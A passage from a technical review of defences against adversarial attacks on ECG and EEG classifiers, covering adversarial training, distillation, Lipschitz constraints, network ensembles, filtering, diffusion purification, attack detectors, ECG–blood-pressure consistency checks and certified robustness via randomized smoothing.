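| None | 35.5, 10.3, 26.2 | 77.2, 67.0, 69.6 |
| Local normalisation | 42.3, 12.9, 40.9 | 81.2, 71.0, 79.5 |
| Adversarial training | 26.1, 20.3, 25.5 | 79.2, 72.6, 73.9 |
| Normalisation and adversarial training | 40.7, 25.0, 40.1 | 80.4, 73.8, 79.6 |
| All three | 41.9, 27.8, 41.3 | 81.6, 75.1, 80.4 |

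Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy on MI1 by 9 points when used alone, but by less than 2 when added to local normalisation. The idea behind ABAT therefore seems sound, since adversarial training reduces clean accuracy less when something else has removed the differences between people. But the normalisation, not the adversarial examples, produced the higher clean accuracy and nearly all the resistance to black-box attacks.

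The protection against white-box attacks is modest. Guessing among MI1's six classes would give 17% accuracy, so 28% is only 11 points above chance. The budgets are also small, since Zhang and Wu attacked EEG decoders with perturbations of 0.05 to 0.1 standard deviations.

Local normalisation also has a practical drawback. Jia and colleagues tested the network on batches of eight trials, so a live interface would have to wait for eight trials or reuse earlier ones. Each trial's classification then depends partly on the others, which gives an attacker another way to influence the result.

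### Adversarial training on ECGs

The clearest success is on single-lead ECGs. In *Defending Against Adversarial Attack in ECG Classification with Adversarial Distillation Training*, Shao, Fu and colleagues trained the 13-layer network that Han and colleagues had attacked, using the same PhysioNet 2017 recordings. They gave equal weight to the loss on unaltered ECGs and the loss on ECGs with smooth adversarial perturbations (SAP).

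They then attacked each trained network directly, with full access to it. Under SAP, accuracy was 42.6% without a defence and 80.4% with adversarial training. Under PGD with ε = 10 (probably microvolts), the figures were 39.1% and 78.6%. Clean accuracy, calculated from the relative falls they report, was 86–87% for every version.

The paper's own method, adversarial distillation, combines adversarial training with distillation, in which a second network learns from the first one's output probabilities instead of the original labels. A recording that looks mostly normal but slightly like atrial fibrillation might get the label "80% normal, 15% fibrillation, 5% other". The second network learns from such labels how similar the classes are. Both networks also train on SAP examples. Accuracy rose to 82.7% under SAP and 81.2% under PGD.

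The gain of 2 to 3 points over ordinary adversarial training was consistent across five training runs, but the method takes a lot of computation. Each batch needs ten attack steps before the network can train on it, and the developer has to train two networks, one after the other.

Distillation without adversarial examples did much worse. It can shrink a network's gradients, which once made it look promising as a defence. The network divides its logits by a "temperature" T before converting them to probabilities, and a higher T gives smaller gradients. However, FGSM and PGD use only the sign of each gradient, so smaller gradients don't stop them unless the computer rounds the gradients to zero. Carlini and Wagner designed their attack partly to defeat distillation, and it did so on images. On ECGs, Shao and colleagues measured an accuracy of 50.8% under SAP, but they apparently left T at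 1, which removes the shrinking.

They also show how much the choice of attack matters. When they computed SAP perturbations on an undefended network and tested the distilled network on the altered ECGs, its accuracy was 76.8% because the perturbations transferred poorly.

Two details make the overall result weaker than it looks. With adversarial distillation, SAP lowered the average F1 score, which weights rare and common classes equally, from about 0.77 to 0.68, a larger fall than in accuracy. The network therefore lost more on the rarer classes, such as atrial fibrillation, than on normal ECGs. Shao and colleagues also tried PGD budgets up to 25 and found that accuracy eventually stopped falling. But 20 steps of size 1 can't move a sample by more than 20, so budgets above 20 didn't make the attack any stronger.

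### The cost on 12-lead ECGs

Christopher Wiedeman and Ge Wang tested adversarial training on two datasets in *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification*. They trained groups of three networks and averaged their outputs. For the adversarially trained groups, they trained ordinary networks on PGD examples for another two hours each, after the initial six hours of ordinary training.

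On PhysioNet 2017, clean accuracy fell only slightly, from 83.8% to 83.4%. Accuracy under PGD rose from 66.8% to 78.6% with ε = 10, and from 2.8% to 53.3% with ε = 50.

On the 12-lead recordings of CPSC2018, the defence lowered accuracy on clean ECGs from 80.3% to 58.4%, which more than doubled the error rate. It raised accuracy under PGD only from 33.0% to 40.4%, with a perturbation budget of 0.025 on leads scaled from −1 to 1.

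Wiedeman and Wang blame the network's limited capacity. The network was almost unchanged, although the 12-lead recordings have many more samples and nine classes instead of four. The perturbation budget and the short additional training may also have contributed. For a lead that peaks at 1 mV, the budget of 0.025 corresponds to 25 µV, two and a half times the probable budget on PhysioNet 2017. The result shows that one training setup failed on 12-lead ECGs, and a larger network might do better.

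### When training data are scarce

Adversarial training can improve a network's performance on unaltered recordings when a developer has few recordings to train on. In *Robust AI-ECG for Predicting Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction*, Yang, Peracchio and colleagues trained a network to recognise from a child's ECG whether the heart's main pumping chamber was weak. They imitated a small hospital by using only 10% of their 124,265 training ECGs.

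In each round of training, the software picks the 30% of ECGs for which the network's predictions are least certain. An autoencoder compresses each of these ECGs, and the software runs 20 steps of PGD on the compressed version. It then reconstructs the ECGs and trains the network on them.

The results are given as the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. The hardest cases were children with pacemakers, whose ECGs mostly show the device's activity. For severe weakness in this group, AUROC was 0.69 with all the data and 0.59 with a tenth of it. Adversarial training raised the 0.59 to 0.67, while perturbing the ECG itself instead of its description gave 0.63. With all the data, adversarial training made little difference.

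This result fits the earlier explanation. A network trained on few examples tends to rely on accidental details, and training on perturbed copies discourages that. With plenty of data, the small details it uses are more often real, so giving them up hurts performance more. Yang and colleagues never attacked the finished network, so by "robust" they mean that it performs well on new patients. It is also unclear whether the autoencoder learned from all the ECGs. If it did, the networks trained on 10% of the data benefited indirectly from the rest.

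### Penalising sensitivity

A developer can also discourage sensitivity directly by adding a penalty to the loss. Jacobian regularisation penalises the squared gradients of the network's outputs with respect to the input. Noise-to-signal regularisation, which Ma and Liang proposed for ECGs in *A Regularization Method to Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*, instead penalises the change that a perturbation can cause in a logit relative to the logit's own size. If the network is roughly linear near x, this ratio is

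ε‖∇z(x)‖₁ / |z(x)|,

where z is the logit of the correct class. In the linear example with a score of −20, an attacker with 10 µV can shift the score by 90, so the ratio is 4.5. Below 1, the attack can't change the sign of the score. The ratio is more informative than the gradient alone, because a steep network can still be safe if its scores are large.

When Shao and colleagues attacked each network directly with SAP on PhysioNet 2017, accuracy was 73.4% with the noise-to-signal penalty and 42.2% with the Jacobian penalty, which was no better than having no defence. They took the strength of the Jacobian penalty from Ma and Liang's work, so it may have been wrong for this dataset. The noise-to-signal penalty is attractive because it achieves much of the benefit of adversarial training without running a many-step attack for every batch.

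A network can still be attacked when its gradient is removed. Shao and colleagues describe an ECG network by Yang and colleagues whose neurons output only a sign, so FGSM and PGD have no gradient to use. The boundary attack HopSkipJump fooled it, although the perturbations were visible. The network was also less accurate than ordinary ones on some data.

### Limiting what the network can amplify

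Chen, Si and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of ECG Classification Based on Lipschitz Constraints*, limit the Lipschitz constant of the last part of their network, CASLCNet, so that a small change in its input can cause only a small change in its output. Instead of a weighted sum, each neuron there computes a distance,

u(x) = ‖x − w‖∞ + b,

where w is a learned reference point. If every entry of x changes by at most d, then u also changes by at most d. Stacking several such layers preserves the limit, so the constant is at most 1 for the whole classifier.

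The limit doesn't cover the earlier convolutional layers, which can amplify a perturbation before it reaches the classifier. CASLCNet reduces this amplification by suppressing channels, which are the outputs of individual filters. Chen, Si and colleagues observed that adversarial ECGs strongly activate channels that clean ECGs of the same class rarely activate. A small auxiliary classifier learns how much each channel matters for each class, predicts the class of the current recording, and turns down the channels that matter little for it. This sets no upper bound on the amplification. A proof of robustness needs a bound on the whole network, as in the EMG networks of Neacsu and colleagues, or a method such as randomized smoothing.

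The network is also trained adversarially, with more weight on recordings it already gets wrong. On single heartbeats from MIT-BIH, its clean accuracy was 92.4%. PGD lowered this to 85.3% with ε = 0.1 and to 23.2% with ε = 0.3. If the heartbeats are scaled from 0 to 1 and each is 1 mV high, these budgets are 100 and 300 µV, so the network kept most of its accuracy under a large perturbation of 100 µV.

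The paper's headline figure for this dataset, 91.03%, combines clean accuracy with the average accuracy across attack budgets, so it is not a measure of accuracy under attack alone. It matches the geometric mean of the two if the average stops at ε = 0.1. Over the stated range, up to ε = 0.3, the geometric mean is about 78%.

The PGD results on CPSC2018 overstate the network's robustness. Under PGD, accuracy was 84.9% with ε = 0.01, the same as on clean ECGs, and 74.7% with ε = 0.1. Chen, Si and colleagues also tested MI-FGSM, which takes many steps like PGD but follows a running average of past gradients. With ε = 0.01 and the same number of steps as PGD, it lowered accuracy to 61.3%, so PGD must have missed perturbations that MI-FGSM found. Larger budgets also allow those perturbations, so the network's robust accuracy is at most 61.3% for every ε from 0.01 upwards, and the figure of 74.7%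 is too high.

This weakens the comparisons with other defences, which use the PGD and SAP attacks. In those comparisons, CASLCNet scored 83 on the composite measure for CPSC2018, compared with 47 for noise-to-signal regularisation and 32 for an ordinary residual network with the same adversarial training. Some of the difference may arise because PGD works badly on CASLCNet.

### Networks that disagree

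An attacker who faces several networks has to fool most of them with one perturbation. This is often easy, because perturbations transfer between similar networks. Wiedeman and Wang tried two ways to make their three networks differ.

The first method, decorrelation, works on the features just before the final layer. It adds a penalty during training when a linear formula can predict one network's features well from another's. Training the networks one after another and storing the features of the earlier ones keeps the added time to about ten minutes, on top of the six hours each network takes. Fourier partitioning gives the networks different inputs. One receives the whole ECG, while the other two receive complementary sets of frequencies.

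Neither method comes close to adversarial training in accuracy under attack. On PhysioNet 2017 with ε = 50, decorrelation raised accuracy under PGD from 2.8% to 15.1%, while combining both methods raised it to 5.6%. On CPSC2018 with ε = 0.025, the combination lowered accuracy from 33.0% to 24.4%. Accuracy on clean ECGs stayed the same or rose slightly. Decorrelation worked best when added to adversarial training. On PhysioNet 2017 with ε = 75, it raised accuracy under attack from 25.8% to 41.7% but lowered accuracy on clean ECGs by 3 points.

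When the three networks disagree, the system can mark an ECG as uncertain and send it to a clinician. Averaged over all possible thresholds, the decorrelated and partitioned group marked 68% of its errors as uncertain under PGD with ε = 50, compared with 16% for an ordinary group. However, the attack was designed only to cause errors. An attacker who knew about the check could target the same wrong class in all three networks, so that they agree and the error is not marked as uncertain.

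### A small network with implausible results

*Making Brain-Computer Interfaces More Secure* (Chowdhury and Hossain, 2026) argues that a small network resists attacks because it has less capacity to learn noise-like patterns. The paper's network has three convolutional layers with 8, 16 and 32 filters, and classifies imagined movements from spectrogram images of the EEG. Its accuracy fell from 88.2% on clean images to 73.0% after an FGSM attack, while EEGNet's fell from 42.4% to 5.3%.

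The comparison is weak because the other networks performed poorly even without an attack. SleepEEGNet, for example, had a clean accuracy of 24.9% on a four-class task, which is chance level. Chowdhury and Hossain don't state the budget for these figures either.

The paper then reports accuracies of 99.9–100% for a "robust model" under FGSM with ε = 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, well above the network's accuracy on clean images. These can't be worst-case figures. The pixels run from 0 to 1, so an attacker with ε = 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey, and no classifier can then do better than guess. The network may have learned to infer the correct class from the perturbation, since FGSM uses that class to compute it. The paper lists adversarial training among its keywords but also names it as future work, and it doesn't explain how the robust model was made. It describes PGD but gives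 no results for it.

### Clean and robust accuracy compared

The table covers defences that researchers attacked directly, with knowledge of the defended network. Budgets are in the ℓ∞ norm and accuracies in per cent. Where there are two numbers, the first is for the undefended network and the second for the defended one. The EEG rows for MI1 and ERP1 give balanced accuracy.

| Defence | Signal | Dataset | Attack | Budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
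|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | ECG | PhysioNet 2017 | SAP | 10 (probably µV) | 86 → 86 | 43 → 80 |
| Adversarial distillation | ECG | PhysioNet 2017 | SAP | 10 (probably µV) | 86 → 86–87 | 43 → 83 |
| Distillation alone | ECG | PhysioNet 2017 | SAP | 10 (probably µV) | 86 → 87 | 43 → 51 |
| Noise-to-signal penalty | ECG | PhysioNet 2017 | SAP | 10 (probably µV) | 86 → 87 | 43 → 73 |
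| Jacobian penalty | ECG | PhysioNet 2017 | SAP | 10 (probably µV) | 86 → 86 | 43 → 42 |
| Adversarial training, three networks | ECG | PhysioNet 2017 | PGD | 50 (probably µV) | 84 → 83 | 3 → 53 |
| Decorrelation, three networks | ECG | PhysioNet 2017 | PGD | 50 (probably µV) | 84 → 84 | 3 → 15 |
| Adversarial training, three networks | ECG | CPSC2018 | PGD | 0.025 on a scale of −1 to 1 | 80 → 58 | 33 → 40 |
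| Decorrelation and partitioning, three networks | ECG | CPSC2018 | PGD | 0.025 on a scale of −1 to 1 | 80 → 80 | 33 → 24 |
| CASLCNet | ECG | MIT-BIH | PGD | 0.1 of the heartbeat's height | 92 | 85 |
| CASLCNet | ECG | CPSC2018 | MI-FGSM | 0.01 on a scale of −1 to 1 | 85 | 61 |
| Federated adversarial training | EEG | MI1 | average of three white-box attacks | 0.01–0.05 standard deviations | 36 → 26 | 10 → 20 |
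| SAFE | EEG | MI1 | average of three white-box attacks | 0.01–0.05 standard deviations | 36 → 42 | 10 → 28 |
| SAFE | EEG | ERP1 | average of three white-box attacks | 0.01–0.05 standard deviations | 77 → 82 | 67 → 75 |
| Small network | EEG | BNCI2014001, as images | FGSM | not stated | 88 | 73 |

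## Can filtering, denoising or detection stop the attacks?

Filters and denoisers clean a recording before the network classifies it, while detectors flag recordings that someone may have altered. Both can protect an existing network without retraining. But ordinary filters leave most of a smooth perturbation in place, and no published study seems to have tested the strongest cleaning method, diffusion-based purification, on ECGs or EEG. Detectors have recognised many white-box attacks on EEG decoders, and nearly all cases where an attacker replaced one person's ECG with another's. The attacker didn't try to evade the detector in either test.

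### The filters in every device

A band-pass filter keeps the frequencies between two limits and weakens the others. Because the filter H is linear, it acts on the signal and the perturbation separately:

H(x + δ) = H(x) + H(δ).

Any part of δ inside the band therefore reaches the network almost unchanged. The PhysioNet 2017 recorder keeps 0.5–40 Hz, so it would remove a 100 Hz perturbation but do much less to the smooth perturbations of Han and colleagues. Their blurring kernels keep about 79% of a component's amplitude at 10 Hz and 17% at 40 Hz, so most of what remains after blurring is well inside the filter's band. Much of the QRS complex lies at 5–20 Hz, so a filter strict enough to remove the perturbation would also distort the recorded heartbeat.

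EEG filters have the same problem. Zhang and colleagues limited their P300 speller template to 0.1–15 Hz, a range that a P300 classifier needs. The square waves that fool SSVEP spellers contain the frequencies those spellers have to measure.

Even the jagged perturbations of plain PGD would partly pass through a 40 Hz low-pass filter. If each plateau lasts ten samples at 300 Hz, the perturbation is a 15 Hz square wave, with 81% of its power at 15 Hz and its next component at 45 Hz. The filter would remove the vertical edges that clinicians notice but keep the 15 Hz component. The remaining perturbation might no longer fool the network, since the filter also removes some of the detail that PGD computed.

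A device's filter offers no protection if the attacker edits the stored file. A developer can put a second filter just before the network, but a white-box attacker can compute gradients through it. Chen and colleagues similarly designed perturbations to pass an ECG device's filters.

### Wavelets, rounding and learned denoisers

Wavelet denoising represents a recording as a sum of short waves of different widths, each scaled by a coefficient, and sets the small coefficients to zero. This should remove a small perturbation from the quiet stretches between heartbeats. But heartbeats produce large coefficients, and any perturbation to those remains. An attacker who knows about the denoiser can concentrate the perturbation in those coefficients. Compression that discards small coefficients has the same weakness.

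Rounding the samples doesn't help much either. Suppose software rounds an ECG to multiples of 20 µV and the attacker adds 10 µV to each sample. About half the samples move up one level, which changes them by 20 µV, and the rest don't change. The average change is still about 10 µV, so the attack shifts a linear classifier's score about as far as it would without rounding.

These arguments are based on how the methods work. Meng, Jiang and Wu included input transformations in their 2023 benchmark of EEG defences, but measurements of robust accuracy after wavelet denoising or compression are hard to find, especially for ECGs.

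Neural networks can also learn to denoise. An autoencoder compresses a noisy recording and reconstructs a clean one. In *Fully-Gated Denoising Auto-Encoder for Artifact Reduction in ECG Signals* (2025), Shaheen, Ye and colleagues built one to reduce the artefacts that wearable recorders pick up. They write that no existing method adequately preserves the shape of the ECG for every type of noise. *TFCDiff* (2025) describes a denoiser, intended for wearable monitors, that handles random mixtures of noise in ten-second ECGs.

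Filters and denoisers were designed to remove ordinary noise, and how well they do that doesn't show how well they stop an attack. A denoiser that has learned to remove muscle noise and movement may leave in a smooth 10 µV adversarial wave as if it were part of the heartbeat. The denoiser is also a neural network, so an attacker with access to it can compute a perturbation that fools both the denoiser and the classifier.

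Hossain, Kamran and colleagues (2021), in *ECG-ATK-GAN*, used a generative network as the classifier instead of cleaning the signal first. The network classified arrhythmias more accurately than other recent networks under six white-box and black-box attacks.

### Purification with diffusion models

A diffusion model is a network that has learned to turn noise into realistic data by removing a little noise at a time. Purification uses it in two stages:

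1. Add Gaussian noise to the suspect recording, giving x + δ + σz, where z is random noise with a standard deviation of 1 and σ sets its strength.
2. Run the diffusion model to remove the noise, and give the result to the classifier.

The added noise is meant to mask the perturbation. As the noise level σ grows, noisy versions of clean and adversarial inputs become harder to tell apart, so the model should produce similar outputs from both. But *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) explains that too little noise leaves the perturbation in place, while too much erases the original content. With too much noise, the model might turn an ECG showing atrial fibrillation into a realistic normal one.

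Hiding a perturbation completely takes a lot of noise. An observer who knew both the original and the altered ECG could tell which one a noisy version came from with probability Φ(‖δ‖₂/2σ), where δ is the perturbation, σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a 30-second ECG with a change of 10 µV at each of 9,000 samples, ‖δ‖₂ is 949 µV. To reduce the observer's success to 60%, σ has to be about 1,870 µV, roughly nine times the ECG's own standard deviation of 200 µV. At practical noise levels, purification therefore depends on the diffusion model failing to reproduce the perturbation, and an attacker can try to make the model reproduce it.

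The best results come from images. Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *NADD*, report a robust accuracy of 44.2% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, against perturbations of up to 4/255 (ℓ∞, on pixels scaled from 0 to 1). That is about 2 points above the previous best. They attacked the system with full knowledge of the purifier and computed gradients through it. *ADBM* criticises earlier evaluations of purification for using weak adaptive attacks, so the higher figures in older papers may be inflated.

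The method's speed matters for monitoring. Nguyen and colleagues report 1.08 seconds per image on a data-centre GPU, compared with 47 seconds for an earlier method. An ECG is a smaller input than an image, but a watch has far less computing power than a data-centre GPU.

Purification isn't limited to high-frequency perturbations, which is encouraging for body signals. Amerehi and Healy (2025), in *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models*, found it effective on images against distortions from low to high frequencies. Researchers have also applied it to other signals that vary over time. Cheng, Yamashita and colleagues (2023) used it to protect a classifier of power-grid events, and *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) studies it for speech. Someone could run the same experiment on ECGs, since diffusion models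 for ECG denoising already exist.

### Three detectors for EEG

Chen and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Artifact Detection in EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces*, made the first comparison of detectors for EEG. They attacked EEGNet, DeepCNN and ShallowCNN on error-related negativity (ERN) and imagined movements, with perturbations of up to 0.1 on the standardised signals (ℓ∞). They then tested three detectors that use the network's own outputs:

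- **Bayesian uncertainty** runs the network repeatedly with some of its neurons randomly switched off and measures how much the answers vary.
- **Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID)** looks at the distances r₁ to r_k from a trial to its k nearest neighbours. It computes −1 divided by the average of log(rᵢ/r_k), which is large when the neighbours are all about equally far away. Adversarial examples should score higher than normal trials.
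- **Mahalanobis distance** measures how far the network's output for a trial lies from the average of the nearest class, relative to the usual spread.

For each detector, a simple classifier learned to separate normal trials from adversarial ones. The table shows the range of the area under the ROC curve (AUC, where 0.5 is chance) across the networks.

| Attack | Task | Uncertainty | LID | Mahalanobis |
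|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | ERN | 0.92–1.00 | 0.89–0.96 | 0.67–0.94 |
| FGSM | movements | 0.61–0.73 | 0.77–0.92 | 0.64–0.92 |
| PGD | ERN | 0.94–1.00 | 0.90–0.97 | 0.71–0.94 |
| PGD | movements | 0.66–0.92 | 0.56–0.95 | 0.75–0.97 |
| Carlini-Wagner | ERN | 0.70–0.77 | 0.82–0.91 | 0.85–0.92 |
| Carlini-Wagner | movements | 0.56–0.63 | 0.72–0.80 | 0.69–0.82 |
| Black-box | ERN | 0.48–0.61 | 0.57–0.79 | 0.48–0.53 |
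| Black-box | movements | 0.46–0.71 | 0.62–0.87 | 0.53–0.81 |

No detector was best in every case. Carlini-Wagner attacks were harder to detect than FGSM and PGD attacks, probably because their perturbations were much smaller. On EEGNet's ERN trials, their average ℓ2 norm was 1.2, compared with 12 for the other two.

The black-box results are the worst, but they somewhat understate how useful the detectors are. Unlike the white-box tests, which used only successful attacks, the black-box tests included perturbations that failed to fool the network, and missing those does no harm.

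A defender won't usually know which attack to expect, so Chen and Wu also trained the detectors on FGSM alone. The detectors still recognised PGD. On Carlini-Wagner attacks against ERN decoders, the AUC of the uncertainty detector fell to 0.23–0.31, below chance. These values are almost exactly 1 minus those of the same detector trained on Carlini-Wagner, so the difference in uncertainty between adversarial and clean trials had reversed. This is probably because FGSM pushes a trial far past the decision boundary, where the network is confident, while Carlini-Wagner stops just beyond it, where the network is uncertain. LID and Mahalanobis distance did better, with AUCs of 0.79–0.91 on the same task.

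The white-box attacker knew everything about the decoder but ignored the detector. Such an attacker could add the detector's score to the loss and search for a perturbation that keeps both low. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detection methods for images this way. Uncertainty was among the hardest to bypass, which is why Chen and Wu included it.

### Disagreement as a warning

In *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification*, Wiedeman and Wang measured disagreement within a group of networks by comparing the uncertainty of the group's average answer with the average uncertainty of the individual networks. If three networks each confidently name a different diagnosis, the group's average answer is highly uncertain while the networks' average uncertainty is low, and the system flags the ECG.

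On PhysioNet 2017, a group of decorrelated networks with different frequency inputs had a smaller advantage over an ordinary group under weak PGD attacks than under strong ones. With ε = 10, it flagged 42% of its errors, compared with 17% for the ordinary group. On 12-lead ECGs with an attack budget of 0.025, it flagged 64%, compared with 27%. These percentages are averages over all possible thresholds.

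On clean 12-lead ECGs, this lowered the share of good outcomes (correct answers that the system accepted or errors that it flagged) from 78% to 72%. None of these attacks was designed to make the networks agree.

### Checking the ECG against blood pressure

A second sensor gives a detector information that the attacker may be unable to change. Each QRS complex triggers a heart contraction that sends a pressure wave through the arteries. *Detecting Signal Injection Attack-Based Morphological Alterations of ECG Measurements* (Cai and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) used arterial blood pressure to recognise altered ECGs with over 90% accuracy.

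Their later detector, described by Cai and Venkatasubramanian (2018), in *Detecting data manipulation attacks on physiological sensor measurements in wearable medical systems*, learns from ten minutes of a person's data and works as follows:

1. Take three seconds of ECG and blood pressure and rescale both to run from 0 to 1.
2. Plot one against the other, so that each moment becomes a point and each heartbeat traces a loop.
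3. Lay a 50×50 grid over the plot and mark every square that contains a point.
4. Try to reconstruct this pattern from two sets of typical patterns. One set comes from the person's own signals, and the other combines that person's blood pressure with other people's ECGs. If the second set gives the better reconstruction, raise an alarm.

They tested it on 33 people, 21 of whom had arrhythmias.

| ECG | Share flagged as altered |
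|---|---|
| The person's own, unaltered | 3.8% (false alarms) |
| From someone else in the group | 99.5% |
| From someone outside the group | 98.9% |
| Synthetic, with the person's own heart rate and wave shapes | 98.2% |
| Synthetic, with an unusual heart rate for that person | 98.7% |

Even the synthetic copy of the person's own heartbeat failed, presumably because its beats didn't line up with the pressure waves. To get past the check, an attacker has to match the timing of every beat or forge the pressure signal as well. The detector relies on the pressure signal being genuine. Radio interference that puts false voltages into ECG electrodes doesn't raise the pressure in an artery, and Cai and Venkatasubramanian assume that the attacker can't tamper with the blood-pressure sensor. The simulated attacks also weren't designed to evade the detector.

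The check would probably miss a small adversarial perturbation. For an ECG that spans 1 mV, each square of the grid is 20 µV high, so a 10 µV change moves a point by at most half a square. A finer grid would not solve the problem, because the beats keep their timing and nearly all of their shape. Comparing the network's diagnosis with the second signal might work better. If the diagnosis is a normal rhythm but the pressure waves arrive at irregular intervals, either the diagnosis or the pressure signal is wrong.

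Continuous blood pressure readings are rarely available outside hospitals, but many watches record the pulse optically (PPG). *Runtime Monitoring and Statistical Approaches for Correlation Analysis of ECG and PPG* (2022) proposes software that continuously checks the timing of events in the ECG and PPG. It validates the correlation between the two signals and suggests attack detection as a use.

### False alarms

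If a monitor classifies consecutive ten-second windows, a detector with a 1% false-positive rate would check 8,640 windows a day and raise about 86 false alarms, or one every 17 minutes. If an attacker altered ten windows that day and the detector caught 99% of them, only about one alarm in ten would be real.

The blood-pressure check would do worse. It makes 28,800 decisions a day, so a false-alarm rate of 3.8% would mean nearly 1,100 false alarms, or about one every 80 seconds. Staff would soon ignore alarms that frequent, although Cai and Venkatasubramanian argue that a few false alarms are better than a missed attack.

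AUC doesn't show this problem because it averages over all thresholds. If scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, a detector with an AUC of 0.92 catches only about 37% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%, and one with an AUC of 0.97 catches about 63%.

Requiring three alarms in a row would reduce false alarms to about one every four months if they were independent, but they won't be, because a loose electrode or a change in the patient's condition affects many windows in succession. The rule also misses any attack that lasts only one or two windows.

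Detection is more practical for occasional recordings. Someone who takes one ECG a day would get a false alarm about every 100 days and could repeat the recording. A wheelchair user doesn't have such an easy remedy. If the interface ignores every suspicious command, an attacker can stop the wheelchair by setting off the detector.

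## What robustness can be proved?

A certificate is a mathematical proof that no perturbation within a stated budget can change a model's output for a particular recording. Han and colleagues called for provable guarantees when they published their attack on ECGs. Researchers have since verified small networks that classify heartbeats and detect seizures, and have bounded the sensitivity of an EMG gesture classifier. Randomized smoothing works with any network, but for a 30-second ECG it typically certifies robustness to changes of only about 1 µV per sample, well below the budgets of published attacks. Jia and Liao claim that their ECG defence, CPR, matches certified robustness, but their evidence is a measurement under one attack.

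### What a certificate says

A certificate with radius R around a recording x means that f(x + δ) = f(x) for every perturbation δ with a norm below R. The only condition is the perturbation's size, so the certificate also covers attacks not yet invented, provided they stay within that bound.

PGD and other attacks give only an upper limit on robust accuracy, because a better attack might cause more errors. Certified accuracy is the share of test recordings that the model classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. It is a lower limit, so the true robust accuracy lies between the two.

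A certified output can still be wrong. For example, a network that calls every ECG "normal" has an infinite certified radius. A certified network can also contain a backdoor, because a trigger larger than the certified radius can change the output without contradicting the proof. Most proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but real devices round numbers, and counterexamples show that rounding can break a guarantee, especially in the 16-bit formats that save power on small devices.

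A certificate can still help after an attacker has altered a recording. If the device certifies a radius R around the altered recording, and the attacker changed the original by less than R, the original lies inside the certified region and would have received the same output.

### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, turn any classifier f into a smoothed classifier g:

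g(x) = the class c for which P( f(x + z) = c ) is largest, with z ~ N(0, σ²I).

In words, software adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every sample, f classifies many such noisy copies, and g returns the most common answer. If f gives the winning class with a probability of at least p, and p is above one half, then g gives the same answer for every perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below

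R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, because a normal variable is less than 2.33 standard deviations above its mean 99% of the time.

The proof doesn't depend on how f works. The noisy copies form a round cloud centred on x, and at least a share p of the cloud lies in the region that f assigns to the winning class. An attacker who adds δ moves the whole cloud by δ. The worst case is a region that ends at a flat wall at right angles to δ, so that the cloud moves straight towards the wall. The wall is then σΦ⁻¹(p) away from x, and after the move the winning class keeps a share of

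Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ ).

The share falls to one half exactly when the centre of the cloud reaches the flat boundary. For a region of any other shape, the share falls by no more than this. A linear classifier's decision boundary is flat, so R is the exact distance to it.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a deep network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most common class as the candidate.
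2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many receive the candidate class. Using new noise prevents a lucky first batch from inflating the count.
3. Use the count to compute a lower confidence bound on the true probability. This bound is p.
4. If p is above one half, report the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, abstain.

The confidence level was set at 99.9%, so each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of giving too large a radius because of an unlucky draw of noise. A monitor that certified 8,640 ten-second windows a day could issue about nine false certificates a day in the worst case.

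When the same share of copies agrees, using more copies gives a larger radius. If 99,100 of 100,000 copies agree, p is 0.990, but if 991 of 1,000 agree, p is only 0.977. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the radius can't exceed about 3.8σ.

The method is slow, taking 110 seconds to certify one photograph with a 50-layer network. Prediction without a certificate needs far fewer copies. With 100 copies it took 0.15 seconds, but the smoothed classifier abstained on 12% of the photographs. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can also force the classifier to abstain with a perturbation slightly smaller than R, by making the vote almost even.

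### The radius for a 30-second ECG

Take a z-scored single-lead ECG with 9,000 samples and a standard deviation of 200 µV before scaling. Let the added noise have σ = 0.25 standard deviations, or 50 µV, and let p be 0.99. Then

R = 0.25 × 2.33 ≈ 0.58 standard deviations, or about 116 µV in the ℓ2 norm.

If the attacker changes all 9,000 samples equally, this radius covers a change of 0.58/√9,000 ≈ 0.006 standard deviations (1.2 µV) per sample. If the attacker changes only 180 samples (0.6 seconds), it covers 0.58/√180 ≈ 0.043 standard deviations (8.7 µV) per sample, and if the attacker changes only one, it covers 116 µV.

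The table compares the radius with the size of attacks on ECGs of the same length. The figure for Han and colleagues is an upper limit because it assumes a change of 10 µV at every sample.

| | ℓ2 norm in standard deviations | Multiple of the certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| Certified radius | 0.58 | 1 |
| Han and colleagues | at most 4.7 | at most 8 |
| Lam and colleagues | 10.9 on average | 19 |
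| Chen and colleagues | 28.5 on average | 49 |

The noise would need a standard deviation of about 2, or 410 µV, to cover the full budget of Han and colleagues with p = 0.99. It would have four times the power of the ECG and would usually be larger than a P wave at any one sample. A network would have difficulty classifying 99% of these noisy copies correctly.

On photographs, accuracy falls as the noise grows. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet photographs at a radius of 0.5, using a network with 67% accuracy on clean images. At a radius of 3, they certified 12%, and accuracy on clean images was 44%.

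They also argue that high-resolution images tolerate more noise, because neighbouring pixels carry much the same information. Sampling an ECG faster has a similar effect. At 1,200 Hz instead of 300 Hz, averaging four neighbouring samples halves the noise, so σ and R can both double. But a change of 10 µV at every sample also has twice the ℓ2 norm, so faster sampling doesn't help against an attack limited by the size of the change at each sample.

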